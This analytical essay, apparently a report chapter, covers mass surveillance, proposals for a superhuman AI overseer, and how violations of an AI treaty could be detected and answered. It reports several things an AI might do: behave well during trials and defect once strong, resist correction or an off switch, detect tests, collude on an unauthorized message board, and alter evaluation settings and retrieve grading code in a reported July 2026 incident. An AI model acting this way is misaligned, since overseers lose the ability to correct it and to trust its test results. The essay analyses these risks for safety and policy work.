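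A second test can reduce the false alarms but lets more plotters through. If the investigation had the same error rates as the software and its errors were independent, it would clear all but about 8,000 of the innocent people, and about half of those still under suspicion would be plotters. But it would also wrongly clear 79 plotters, raising the number missed from 80 to 159. That trade-off would be excellent for ordinary crime but bad if a single plotter could kill billions, and the authorities would then be under pressure to act on weak suspicion.

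Monitoring fewer people helps. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the software would flag about 180 of the almost 180,000 regular authors on genetic techniques whom Sotos counted. A small police unit could investigate 180 people carefully and discreetly, although the ratio of innocent people to plotters among them would be just as high unless these authors were more inclined to mass murder than other people.

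### What deployed systems have found

The 99 percent in the example is an assumption. No one has measured how well software detects people planning a global catastrophe, because there are hardly any known cases. Existing systems look for terrorists and ordinary criminals, and their record is mixed at best.

From 2001 the NSA collected records of who called whom, and when, for most telephone calls in the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to classified files, reported on the program in January 2014. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation or directly helped to discover an unknown plot. They had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack. In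 2015 Congress replaced the program with a narrower one, which cost about $100 million over four years. The board reported in 2020 that the narrower program had given the FBI new information only twice, and that one of those leads resulted in an investigation.

This is good evidence that the records were poor value for money, but weaker evidence about whether the program could detect rare plots. If there had been only three unknown plots and the program had an even chance of detecting each, it would still have found none about 12 percent of the time. The board had a much more favorable view of another NSA program, which collected the communications of particular foreigners abroad. In about thirty cases, that program had provided the first clue to unknown terrorists or plots. Collecting more about people already of interest seems to work better than collecting a little about everyone.

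Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. In a Los Angeles trial published in 2015, patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime by about 7 percent, though some of the researchers had founded the company that sold the algorithm. Results elsewhere have been worse. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. RAND researchers found that being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot, and that only 3 of the city's next 405 homicide victims were on it. In 2023 the news site *The Markup* compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 were right.

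Burglaries and shootings are easier for an algorithm to forecast than a plot to release a pathogen, because the police have thousands of past examples of those crimes and can soon see whether a forecast was correct. But a pathogen plot requires unusual purchases and skills, while burglary takes hardly any preparation. Software that looked for those purchases might do better than these results suggest, but using it would mean monitoring research.

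China's policing platform in Xinjiang comes closest to the systems that Bostrom and Turchin describe. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits in a region of about 25 million people. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it marked people as suspicious for behavior such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbors. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they described as "education and training", and placed 706 under criminal detention.

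Another leak gives a rough false-alarm rate from a real system. In 2017 and 2018 the police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, searched 1.2 million phones for files on a list of supposedly violent or terrorist material. Human Rights Watch found that there were matches on about 1,400 of them, or 0.12 percent, which is close to the rate in the worked example. More than half of the matching files were common religious material.

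Chinese officials point out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. But the police were detaining people on a huge scale during the same period, so this does not establish that the platform can find plotters. Police who locked up one person in ten at random would catch about one plotter in ten. Xinjiang does show that a capable state can build and run mass surveillance within a few years, and that the people who operate it may treat a weak signal as proof of guilt.

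The best evidence about how well monitoring catches rare plots would come from staged ones. In 2015 US government testers tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through airport security, and reportedly succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a successful hijacking had not revealed this weakness. NIST can test DNA screening in the same way, by sending suppliers orders for dangerous sequences and counting how many they fill. Testing a Panopticon would be much harder, because hundreds of people would have to pose as plotters for months without the freedom officers knowing it was a test.

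## Giving oversight to a superhuman AI

Narrow AI can flag eight million people as suspicious, but someone still has to judge which of them are dangerous and decide what to do. The third route gives that work to a superhuman AI, which would watch the world and act on its own judgment within whatever limits its builders managed to set. Nobody has built such an overseer, so most of the debate is about designs, though the behavior of AI models in 2026 provides some evidence.

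### Four designs

Goertzel has specified his AI Nanny in more detail than most. It would connect to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge force of robots, along with self-driving cars, robot factories and the automation systems of buildings. Its builders would give it an explicit list of goals, and it would choose whichever action it calculated would serve them best. Several of the goals are limits:

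- It must strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence.
- It must avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance.
- It must stay open to the suggestion, from thoughtful people, that it is misinterpreting its goals.
- It must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The list also includes mandates to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. A designer who only wanted to prevent catastrophes could drop them, because the vulnerable world hypothesis does not require them and they give the machine many more decisions to make. The handover passes power to another machine rather than back to people, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries if nobody has worked out how to build a safe successor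 after 200 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed building the permanent solution straight away. His "Friendly AI" would be a superintelligence that keeps its goals friendly to humans however often it rewrites itself. If it were built first, it could stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) argues that somebody has to stop the other AI projects because, if each carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival shrinks with every new one. At a risk of 1 percent per project, it falls to about 37 percent after a hundred.

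Dewey finds four strategies that could plausibly end this dangerous period: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own, a project whose human members use AI to enforce their decisions, or a decisive advantage from some other technology. Both AI strategies require the world to trust the AI, and the AI-empowered project also requires it to trust the AI's owners. The AI could be proactive and prevent rivals from appearing, or reactive and step in only when one became dangerous. A reactive AI would threaten other states much less, but it would have to win every contest with a rival AI that already existed.

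Turchin and colleagues describe a design in which many superhuman AIs with different goals would watch one another, with no single overseer. Together they would be more intelligent than any one that turned dangerous, much as an immune system outmatches a single cancerous cell. Their different goals would protect against a mistake in any one AI's values. Two AIs might settle into a cold war, a few dozen might behave like today's states, and billions might live together roughly as people do. Turchin and colleagues expect many AIs to appear at about the same time if AI improves slowly and developers share their work. They concede that the balance could collapse into war or rule by one AI. A rogue AI might also succeed with one quick act, such as releasing a virus, before the others could respond.

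The most cooperative design comes from arms control. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, notes that intelligent software, unlike nuclear weapons, could help enforce an arms control agreement. Rival states would build an AI together and let it into their laboratories and data centers. It could examine everything but report only violations, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) also discuss a less cooperative version, which resembles the Narrow AI Nanny. Some powers gain a decisive advantage from early AI systems and use them to impose safety rules, so that the world can "go slow" on later steps.

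| Design | Who acts against a dangerous project | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | One AI with fixed goals and limited self-improvement | Its builders can state the goals well enough, and the limits hold for up to 200 years |
| First superhuman AI | One AI that keeps improving itself, or the people who own it | Its goals survive its own rewriting, and no rival is close behind |
| Many AIs | The AIs that are not dangerous | They don't side with the dangerous one, and they can respond in time |
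| Treaty AI | An AI that rival states build together, or the states it reports to | Each state can confirm that the others have hidden nothing in it |

### What a superhuman overseer might do better

Turchin argues for a superhuman AI overseer on the grounds that preventing catastrophes requires control, and control is mainly a matter of predicting the future correctly, so the best predictor should be in charge. Large human institutions often predict badly and therefore tend to use too much force. For example, a government that noticed a danger at the last minute might send soldiers, when an overseer that had seen it years earlier might only have had to withhold a license.

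Better prediction requires evidence as well as intelligence. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate had to fall to one in a million before half of the flagged people were plotters. A superhuman AI could achieve that only if plotters behave differently from everyone else in ways that sensors record. Some things are also hard for anyone to predict. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Turchin's expectation that a superintelligence could predict all possible catastrophes far in advance therefore looks too optimistic.

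Speed is a more certain advantage. Shulman and Armstrong note that, with enough computing power, AIs could think much faster than people or run as a great many copies. They could easily replace the nine million officers whom Bostrom's Panopticon might need to review its alarms. Speed would matter most if AI began to design better AI. A state a few months behind might then be many technological generations behind, and a violator could become strong enough to withstand sanctions before other governments had agreed on any. But this speed also makes detailed human supervision impossible. If an AI makes one decision a second and a supervisor needs ten minutes to check each, the supervisor can check only one in 600.

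A superhuman AI might also make promises that governments cannot make credibly, because governments may hesitate to punish a violator that is an ally or has become dangerous. In the earlier model of cheating, a member that gained 80 by cheating and risked a penalty of 160 would comply if the chance of detection was above one in three. If it thought the others were only 50% likely to impose the penalty, it would count the penalty as 80 and comply only if the chance of detection was above one in two. An AI certain to impose the penalty would bring that threshold back to one in three. But nobody could cancel an unbreakable commitment when the sensors were wrong. States could also erase an AI inspector's memory after each visit, which they cannot do with a human inspector who has read a rival's code.

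### The remedy as the main risk

An AI powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe could also cause one. Shulman and Armstrong, drawing on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, explain that it could do so without malice. Whatever its goals, an AI can usually achieve them better with more resources and stronger protection against attack. An AI with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to accumulate power and to stop people from correcting it.

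Goertzel answers that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them. He reads Omohundro's argument as mainly evolutionary, so he thinks it applies to AIs that compete with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. This answer is only partly convincing, because an AI whose goals were wrong from the start could be dangerous without changing them, and extra resources are useful even without a competitor. The Nanny's instructions also include preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, which, read literally, could include a new off switch.

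Goertzel admits that nobody can state the goals precisely. He relies on the instruction that the Nanny be open-minded about having misinterpreted them, and concedes that it might misinterpret that instruction too. His main defense is that the alternatives may be worse. If the world faces a 30 percent risk of catastrophe without an overseer, and an overseer would remove that risk, building it makes sense only if it has less than a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If a treaty and narrow AI could cut the risk to 15 percent, the overseer's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be below 15 percent.

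The same reasoning applies to timing. Suppose an overseer built today has a 20 percent chance of causing disaster, ten more years of research would reduce this to 5 percent, and the world runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in each year of waiting. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for building now. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the total would rise to about 22 percent and waiting would be worse. The case for an early overseer therefore depends on the danger being both high and immediate.

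Goertzel also assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself without limit. Turchin and colleagues cite an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that the Nanny would require solutions to almost all the same safety problems. The history of AI since 2011 has strengthened this objection. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals written by its designers, and he allowed that a Nanny might be harder to build from a system they poorly understood. Today's leading models are systems of this second kind. Developers train a neural network on a vast amount of data and then have to test it to find out what it has learned to do.

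MIRI has changed its mind about building an overseer. According to Turchin and colleagues, it planned in the 2000s to create the first Friendly AI and later turned to safety research that others could use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four possible courses for AI and finds that only one avoids an unacceptable level of catastrophic harm. On that course, countries build an "off switch", MIRI's term for the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it to halt frontier development for a long time. This amounts to choosing control by treaty over control by superhuman AI.

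### One attempt

Engineers rarely succeed on the first attempt with something entirely new. SpaceX's first three rockets failed before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. If each attempt at an overseer had a 70 percent chance of success and failures did no harm, three attempts would give a 97 percent chance that at least one worked. But Turchin argues that there would be only one attempt at a world-governing superintelligence, which would leave the chance at 70 percent. Goertzel writes only "Oops" about the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took control.

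Goertzel wants people to see how the Nanny behaves before they give it much power. It might begin by advising inspectors, then run inspections in one country, and take on enforcement only after working well for years. However, Shulman and Armstrong warn that an AI with harmful goals could look benevolent while it was weak and cause great harm once it was strong. Behaving badly during a trial would gain it little and might get it switched off.

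The value of a trial therefore depends on how likely an untrustworthy AI is to wait until the trial ends before misbehaving. Suppose the builders are 90 percent sure that an overseer is trustworthy. If an untrustworthy one would misbehave during the trial four times in five, a clean trial raises their confidence to about 98 percent. If it would misbehave only one time in twenty, a clean trial leaves them at just over 90 percent. Gradual introduction is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but it detects deception poorly. This is a reason to begin trials while AI systems are still clumsy enough to be caught, and to treat each case of bad behavior as valuable evidence.

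### Too weak or too strong

Limiting the AI's abilities would make it safer but might leave it unable to do the job. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that no AI can be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example of a strong enough act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. An AI that could do that against the will of every major government could do almost anything else.

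Turchin and colleagues look for a "Goldilocks" path between an AI too weak to control research and one too strong for people to control. They distinguish four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is an AI that relies on a vast store of knowledge instead of quick thinking, the third is a network of narrow AIs that acts as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's full version. Goertzel describes the Nanny's intelligence as only somewhat above the human level but compares the gap to the one between humans and apes. Turchin and colleagues think such a system would be as hard to control as any other very powerful AI.

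Turchin and colleagues suggest building the knowledge-based version from many opaque neural networks. Such an AI would struggle to redesign itself and would be too large to escape onto the internet. But if the networks are too opaque for the AI to understand, inspectors will probably not understand them either. Turchin and colleagues also favor Drexler's idea of superintelligence as a collection of separate tools, none with goals of its own. The writer Gwern Branwen objects that a tool becomes more useful when it can act independently, so tools tend to turn into agents. Commercial developers have moved in that direction, and by 2026 their leading models routinely worked as agents.

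Yudkowsky's dilemma is most serious for a single actor that has to overcome everyone else's resistance. If the main governments want the system, they can supply the police, the courts and the access to data centers, and the AI only has to read the evidence. An AI working under a treaty could therefore be much weaker than one that had to impose its will, though it would still have to cope with AIs built in secret.

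Any limit on an overseer's intelligence also becomes riskier with time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an overseer with a thousand times the computing power of a covert project would lose that advantage in just under four years. Goertzel replies that the Nanny would be smart enough to notice a rival project early, like a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. He may be right, but an AI forbidden to improve quickly would then have to suppress research on AI methods almost from its first day, for up to 200 years.

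### Provoking rivals

People who run other AI projects would have reason to act against an overseer before anyone switched it on. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch imagines an institution that plans to use advanced AI to forcibly shut down all other AI projects, which many safety researchers at the time called a "pivotal act". Critch argues that such a plan would make rivals fear that the institution might destroy the world by mistake, and make them more desperate to build advanced AI first. The plan would also require staff who were willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Their chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might take the AI and use it to pursue their own idea of the greater good.

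Governments would have stronger reasons to object. Turchin and colleagues point out that an American AI shutting down a Chinese one might count as an act of war under international law, and that a government expecting such an attack might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They recall the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's view that building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. Even advising developers to program the first AI to take over the world could have legal consequences, which might discourage researchers from publishing safety work.

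In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, greater enmity between the teams lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain and still win. A leader that promises to disarm everyone after winning gives its rivals good reason to think its victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Critch still thinks humanity needs a large change of course, but wants many institutions to bring it about in steps. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that run rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build part of it. Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused.

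Building the system in steps reduces the fear of a sudden takeover and gives states time to object, but the finished system would need about as much power as one imposed by a single institution. A reader of Critch's essay added that a system complex enough to recognize a rogue AI would also be complex enough for the AI to hack. Another reader asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI in China, since a false alarm would look much like a missile attack.

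### How many tests would be enough

Suppose an overseer passes all of n independent tests. If it fails in a share p of cases, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so testers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

An overseer that made a million grave decisions a year would make 100 million in a century. If the world could accept one failure in that time, the failure rate would have to be below one in 100 million, and testers would need 300 million tests without a failure to establish that. Even this standard is lenient, because it leaves only a 37 percent chance of a century without a failure.

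| Grave decisions a year | Clean tests for an average of one failure a century | Clean tests for a 99% chance of no failure in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 300 million | 30 billion |

If each test took a minute, ten thousand copies of the overseer could run 300 million tests in three weeks. Checking the results would take longer. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would occupy 25,000 people for a year. Testers could have another AI check the results, but they would have to test that AI as well. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 470 million. If the developers then repaired the fault, they would have to start the tests again, because the system would be different.

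These figures also hold only if the tests resemble real use. No test can give an overseer actual power over the world, and an AI able to outthink governments might well notice the difference. Suppose it recognized 99.9 percent of the tests and always behaved well in those. Only 300,000 of the 300 million tests would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the true failure rate could be as high as one in 100,000, or a thousand failures a century. Making the tests harder to recognize would help more than adding tests of the same kind.

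Aircraft designers have faced a similar problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to show this. Engineers instead calculate the risk from parts whose failures they understand, and they add backups that should fail separately. This can still go wrong, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts and calculate how often each will fail.

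Backups could still help. If three AIs each acted wrongly once in 1,000 cases, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong together only once in a billion cases. But if they shared just 1 percent of their errors, they would be wrong together once in 100,000 cases, which is again a thousand failures a century. Requiring all three to agree before acting would also make them miss more real threats. If each overlooked one in 1,000, the group would fail to act on about three in 1,000.

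Mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many tests. Programmers already prove that some software does exactly what its specification requires, and AI is making such proofs easier to write. Writing the specification remains difficult, because nobody can define "harms people" precisely enough for a proof. Proofs seem more useful for narrow properties, such as a treaty AI being unable to send anything except a short report.

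A single AI overseer should meet a stricter standard than people do, because a flaw in it would affect every country at once. People make far more mistakes than such a standard would allow. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. But courts make their errors one at a time, and appeals correct some of them. A designer should reserve the strictest standard for errors that nobody could reverse. Wrongly closing a laboratory for a week is a serious error, but the world could tolerate it more than once a century.

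The easiest improvement is probably to give the overseer fewer grave decisions. People could also review those it still makes. At ten hours of work per decision, about 5,000 full-time staff could review a million decisions a year. Review would slow decisions, but many about laboratories and licenses can wait a day.

### The July 2026 attack as evidence

Today's models fall far short of this standard, and the July attack on Hugging Face is also evidence against the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. If each had decided independently, with a 1 percent chance of joining, only about 12 would have joined. Turchin and colleagues want the AIs in their network to have different goals,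 and the agents in one company's evaluation probably varied much less. Even so, a designer would need evidence that AIs from different developers would not join forces in the same way.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An AI overseer's clean record would be weak evidence of good behavior if the overseer could access the system that kept the record.

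Examining a model's internal activity could reduce the dependence on tests of behavior. If a monitor used that activity to stop 99 percent of an overseer's failures before they did harm, the number of tests needed would fall from 300 million to 3 million, provided that the monitor also caught the kinds of failure that the tests had missed.

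## Responding to a violation in time

Whether inspectors, software or a superhuman AI detects a violation, somebody still has to stop it before it succeeds. The condition for success is

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

The clock starts when the violation begins, not when somebody notices it, so a slow search leaves less time for everything that follows.

### A month-long training run

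A hidden cluster of 1,000 AI chips would exceed the draft AI treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues set deadlines for parts of the response. A state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's executive council then calls for an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The draft has no deadlines for the remaining steps, so the table uses an assumed two or three days for each.

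| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state explains itself | 5 | Draft treaty |
| The council agrees on an inspection | 3 | Assumption |
| The state admits the inspectors | 1 | Draft treaty |
| The inspectors establish what the chips are doing | 3 | Assumption |
| The council finds a violation and agrees on a response | 3 | Assumption |
| Somebody shuts the cluster down | 2 | Assumption |
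| Time left for detecting the cluster | 12 | 29 minus 17 |

Detection is likely to take longer than the twelve days available, because intelligence agencies may never find the site. Suppose they are equally likely to spot it on any day and would need 90 days on average. Their chance of spotting it within 12 days is about 12 percent (1 − e^(−12/90)). Cutting the later steps from 17 days to five would raise this only to 23 percent. Looking earlier would help more. If the agencies could also have noticed the cluster during two months in which its owners were collecting and installing the chips, the chance would be 55 percent. Faster diplomacy makes a large difference only when intelligence is already good. With an average search of 10 days, the same cut would raise the chance of stopping the run from 70 to 91 percent.

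Better training methods shorten the breakout time. Even at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a year later the thousand chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten days, less than the 17 days needed for the response alone. Larger clusters are faster still, and a government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips could pass the limit in seven hours.

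Crossing the limit is not yet a catastrophe, however, since developers have already trained dozens of models above it. The thousand chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. A strict limit therefore gives governments time to respond, but only if they act when a state crosses it rather than waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

### Years for a bomb, hours for a virus

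A state that starts from nothing has usually needed several years to build a nuclear weapon, and the large plants involved give other governments many chances to notice. But once a state has highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, it could make a weapon within weeks, so the IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity of either material within a month. For low-enriched uranium, it allows a year.

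Negotiators can also lengthen the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. By 2024, six years after the United States left the agreement, American officials estimated this time at one or two weeks, although making a usable weapon from the material would have taken longer.

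Once somebody releases a contagious virus, the authorities may have only hours to contain it, because an infected traveler can board a plane the same day. They probably won't know about the release until people fall ill. If cases double every three days, one infection becomes about a thousand in a month. The useful time to respond is therefore the weeks or months before the release, when the attacker is ordering DNA, growing the virus and testing it.

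Acting on a suspicion can also provoke the attack. In March 1995 Japanese police were preparing to raid the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had made the nerve gas sarin. The cult learned of the plan and released sarin in the Tokyo subway two days before the raid, killing more than a dozen people. A pandemic virus, unlike sarin, would spread from person to person, so police would have to secure the material at the same moment they revealed their interest in it.

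### From a demand for explanation to military attack

Governments have tried every level of response against nuclear programs, with very different results.

| Response | Main case | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for explanation | North Korea, 1993 | Continued |
| Loss of benefits | North Korea, 2002 | Accelerated |
| Sanctions | North Korea from 2006; Iran, 2006–2015 | North Korea continued; Iran accepted limits for a few years |
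| Supply cut-off | Libya, 2003 | Ended |
| Sabotage | Iran (Stuxnet), 2009–2010 | Delayed, probably by two years at most |
| Military attack | Iraq, 1981; Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Iraq's went underground; Iran's suffered heavy damage, but its present state is unknown |

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993, after the United States had supplied satellite images, the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but the dispute over the plutonium remained unresolved.

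Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In 2002 the United States accused it of enriching uranium in secret, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks and restarted its reactor. The benefits had delayed plutonium production for eight years, but withdrawing them removed North Korea's main reason to keep the freeze. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and the country has since carried out five more.

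Sanctions worked better against Iran, but slowly. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, and Iran accepted the limits of the nuclear agreement in July 2015. In the meantime, it went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. A state has little reason to give up a program if it expects sanctions to return even when it complies. Iran declared the agreement over after UN sanctions returned in 2025, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

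The clearest success, Libya's nuclear disarmament, followed a supply cut-off. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear program that December and let foreign experts take the equipment away. Years of sanctions, secret negotiations already under way and the recent invasion of Iraq also contributed. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

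Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at the Iranian plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the overall delay range from a few months to two years. The worm could act quickly once inside the plant, but its makers had been working on it since about 2006. No government could prepare something similar in two days against a data center it had just discovered.

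On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could load its fuel. Bombing it after fueling could have spread radioactive material. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, in buildings that IAEA inspectors did not find before 1991. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack made Saddam Hussein determined to pursue a bomb, which he had not been before. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Both claims could be true, since the attack may have blocked the faster route to a bomb and also made Iraq try harder to get one.

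Israel bombed another reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria doesn't seem to have rebuilt it. Like Libya, Syria depended on foreign suppliers, whereas North Korea and Iran could replace most of what they lost. There are too few cases to be sure that this explains the difference. If it does, force and embargoes would work worst against the leading AI powers, which have the most experts and chips.

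### What the attacks on Iran achieved

Iran's program was much more advanced when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on June 13, 2025. The United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant on June 12, and no inspector has seen it. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and hit more nuclear facilities.

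Before the first attack, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. By November 2026 they could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. That stock is enriched to 60 percent and contains more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. A hidden plant with a few hundred advanced centrifuges could probably enrich enough of it to bomb grade for one weapon within weeks.

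The attacks therefore made Iran's known facilities much less dangerous but a secret program much harder to detect. They certainly delayed large-scale enrichment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks also ended Iran's effort to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons or led Iran to continue it in secret. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

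The attacks could also affect inspections elsewhere. Military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. It also says that Washington's offer of $20 million for information about the program could tempt inspectors to spy. An AI treaty would face the same problem if governments saw an inspector's report as the first step toward an airstrike.

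Of all these responses, only sabotage and military attack could stop a 29-day training run. Sanctions take years, and a supply cut-off leaves the violator with the chips it already has. Even an attack has to come before the run ends, because a finished model can fit on a portable drive and destroying the data center would not destroy the copies. Israel similarly had to strike Osirak before Iraq loaded the fuel. The threat of slower responses can still deter states from cheating.

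### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might deter one another with threats of sabotage even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will try to disable a rival's project as it approaches superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of its AI. A rival that expects to be sabotaged has a reason not to start the project.

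The threatened responses also escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with a training run. It could then openly attack the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say this standoff may soon exist anyway and that they are not calling for attacks. They contrast it with plans for a single group to disable the world's AI chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also favors deterrence, because it would slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race does.

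The delay caused by sabotage depends on how much work the developers lose. Suppose a training run needs 90 days and saboteurs interrupt it at random, once every 30 days on average. If each interruption forces the developers to start again, they will need about 570 days on average (30 × (e^3 − 1)). If they can resume from a sound copy saved the day before, they will need only about 92 days, plus any time for repairs. Saboteurs would therefore delay the project longer by corrupting the model unnoticed, so that the developers no longer know which copies are sound, or by destroying equipment that takes months to replace.

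One objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence needs red lines that everyone understands and rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the plan also assumes a stage of AI progress that rivals can both see and interrupt in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI without human researchers. This narrows the problem but does not remove it, because companies are handing research over to AI gradually and the change is hard for outsiders to see. If rivals faced five ambiguous projects a year, and each had a 1 percent chance of provoking a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be about 39 percent.

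Critics also doubt that states could find and reach every project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that a bid for superintelligence would need huge data centers, which are hard to hide. Moving them into hardened bunkers would take years, during which rivals could see the work and act. This seems right for the largest projects today, but it gives little protection against a project that uses a thousand chips in an ordinary building or many small sites working together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that a project's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. Developers are unlikely to keep security within those limits for long.

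The most serious worry is escalation. To limit it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, develop cyberattacks so that they do not have to use missiles, and build data centers far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better security made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A nuclear power might also see a strike on its data centers as the start of a larger war.

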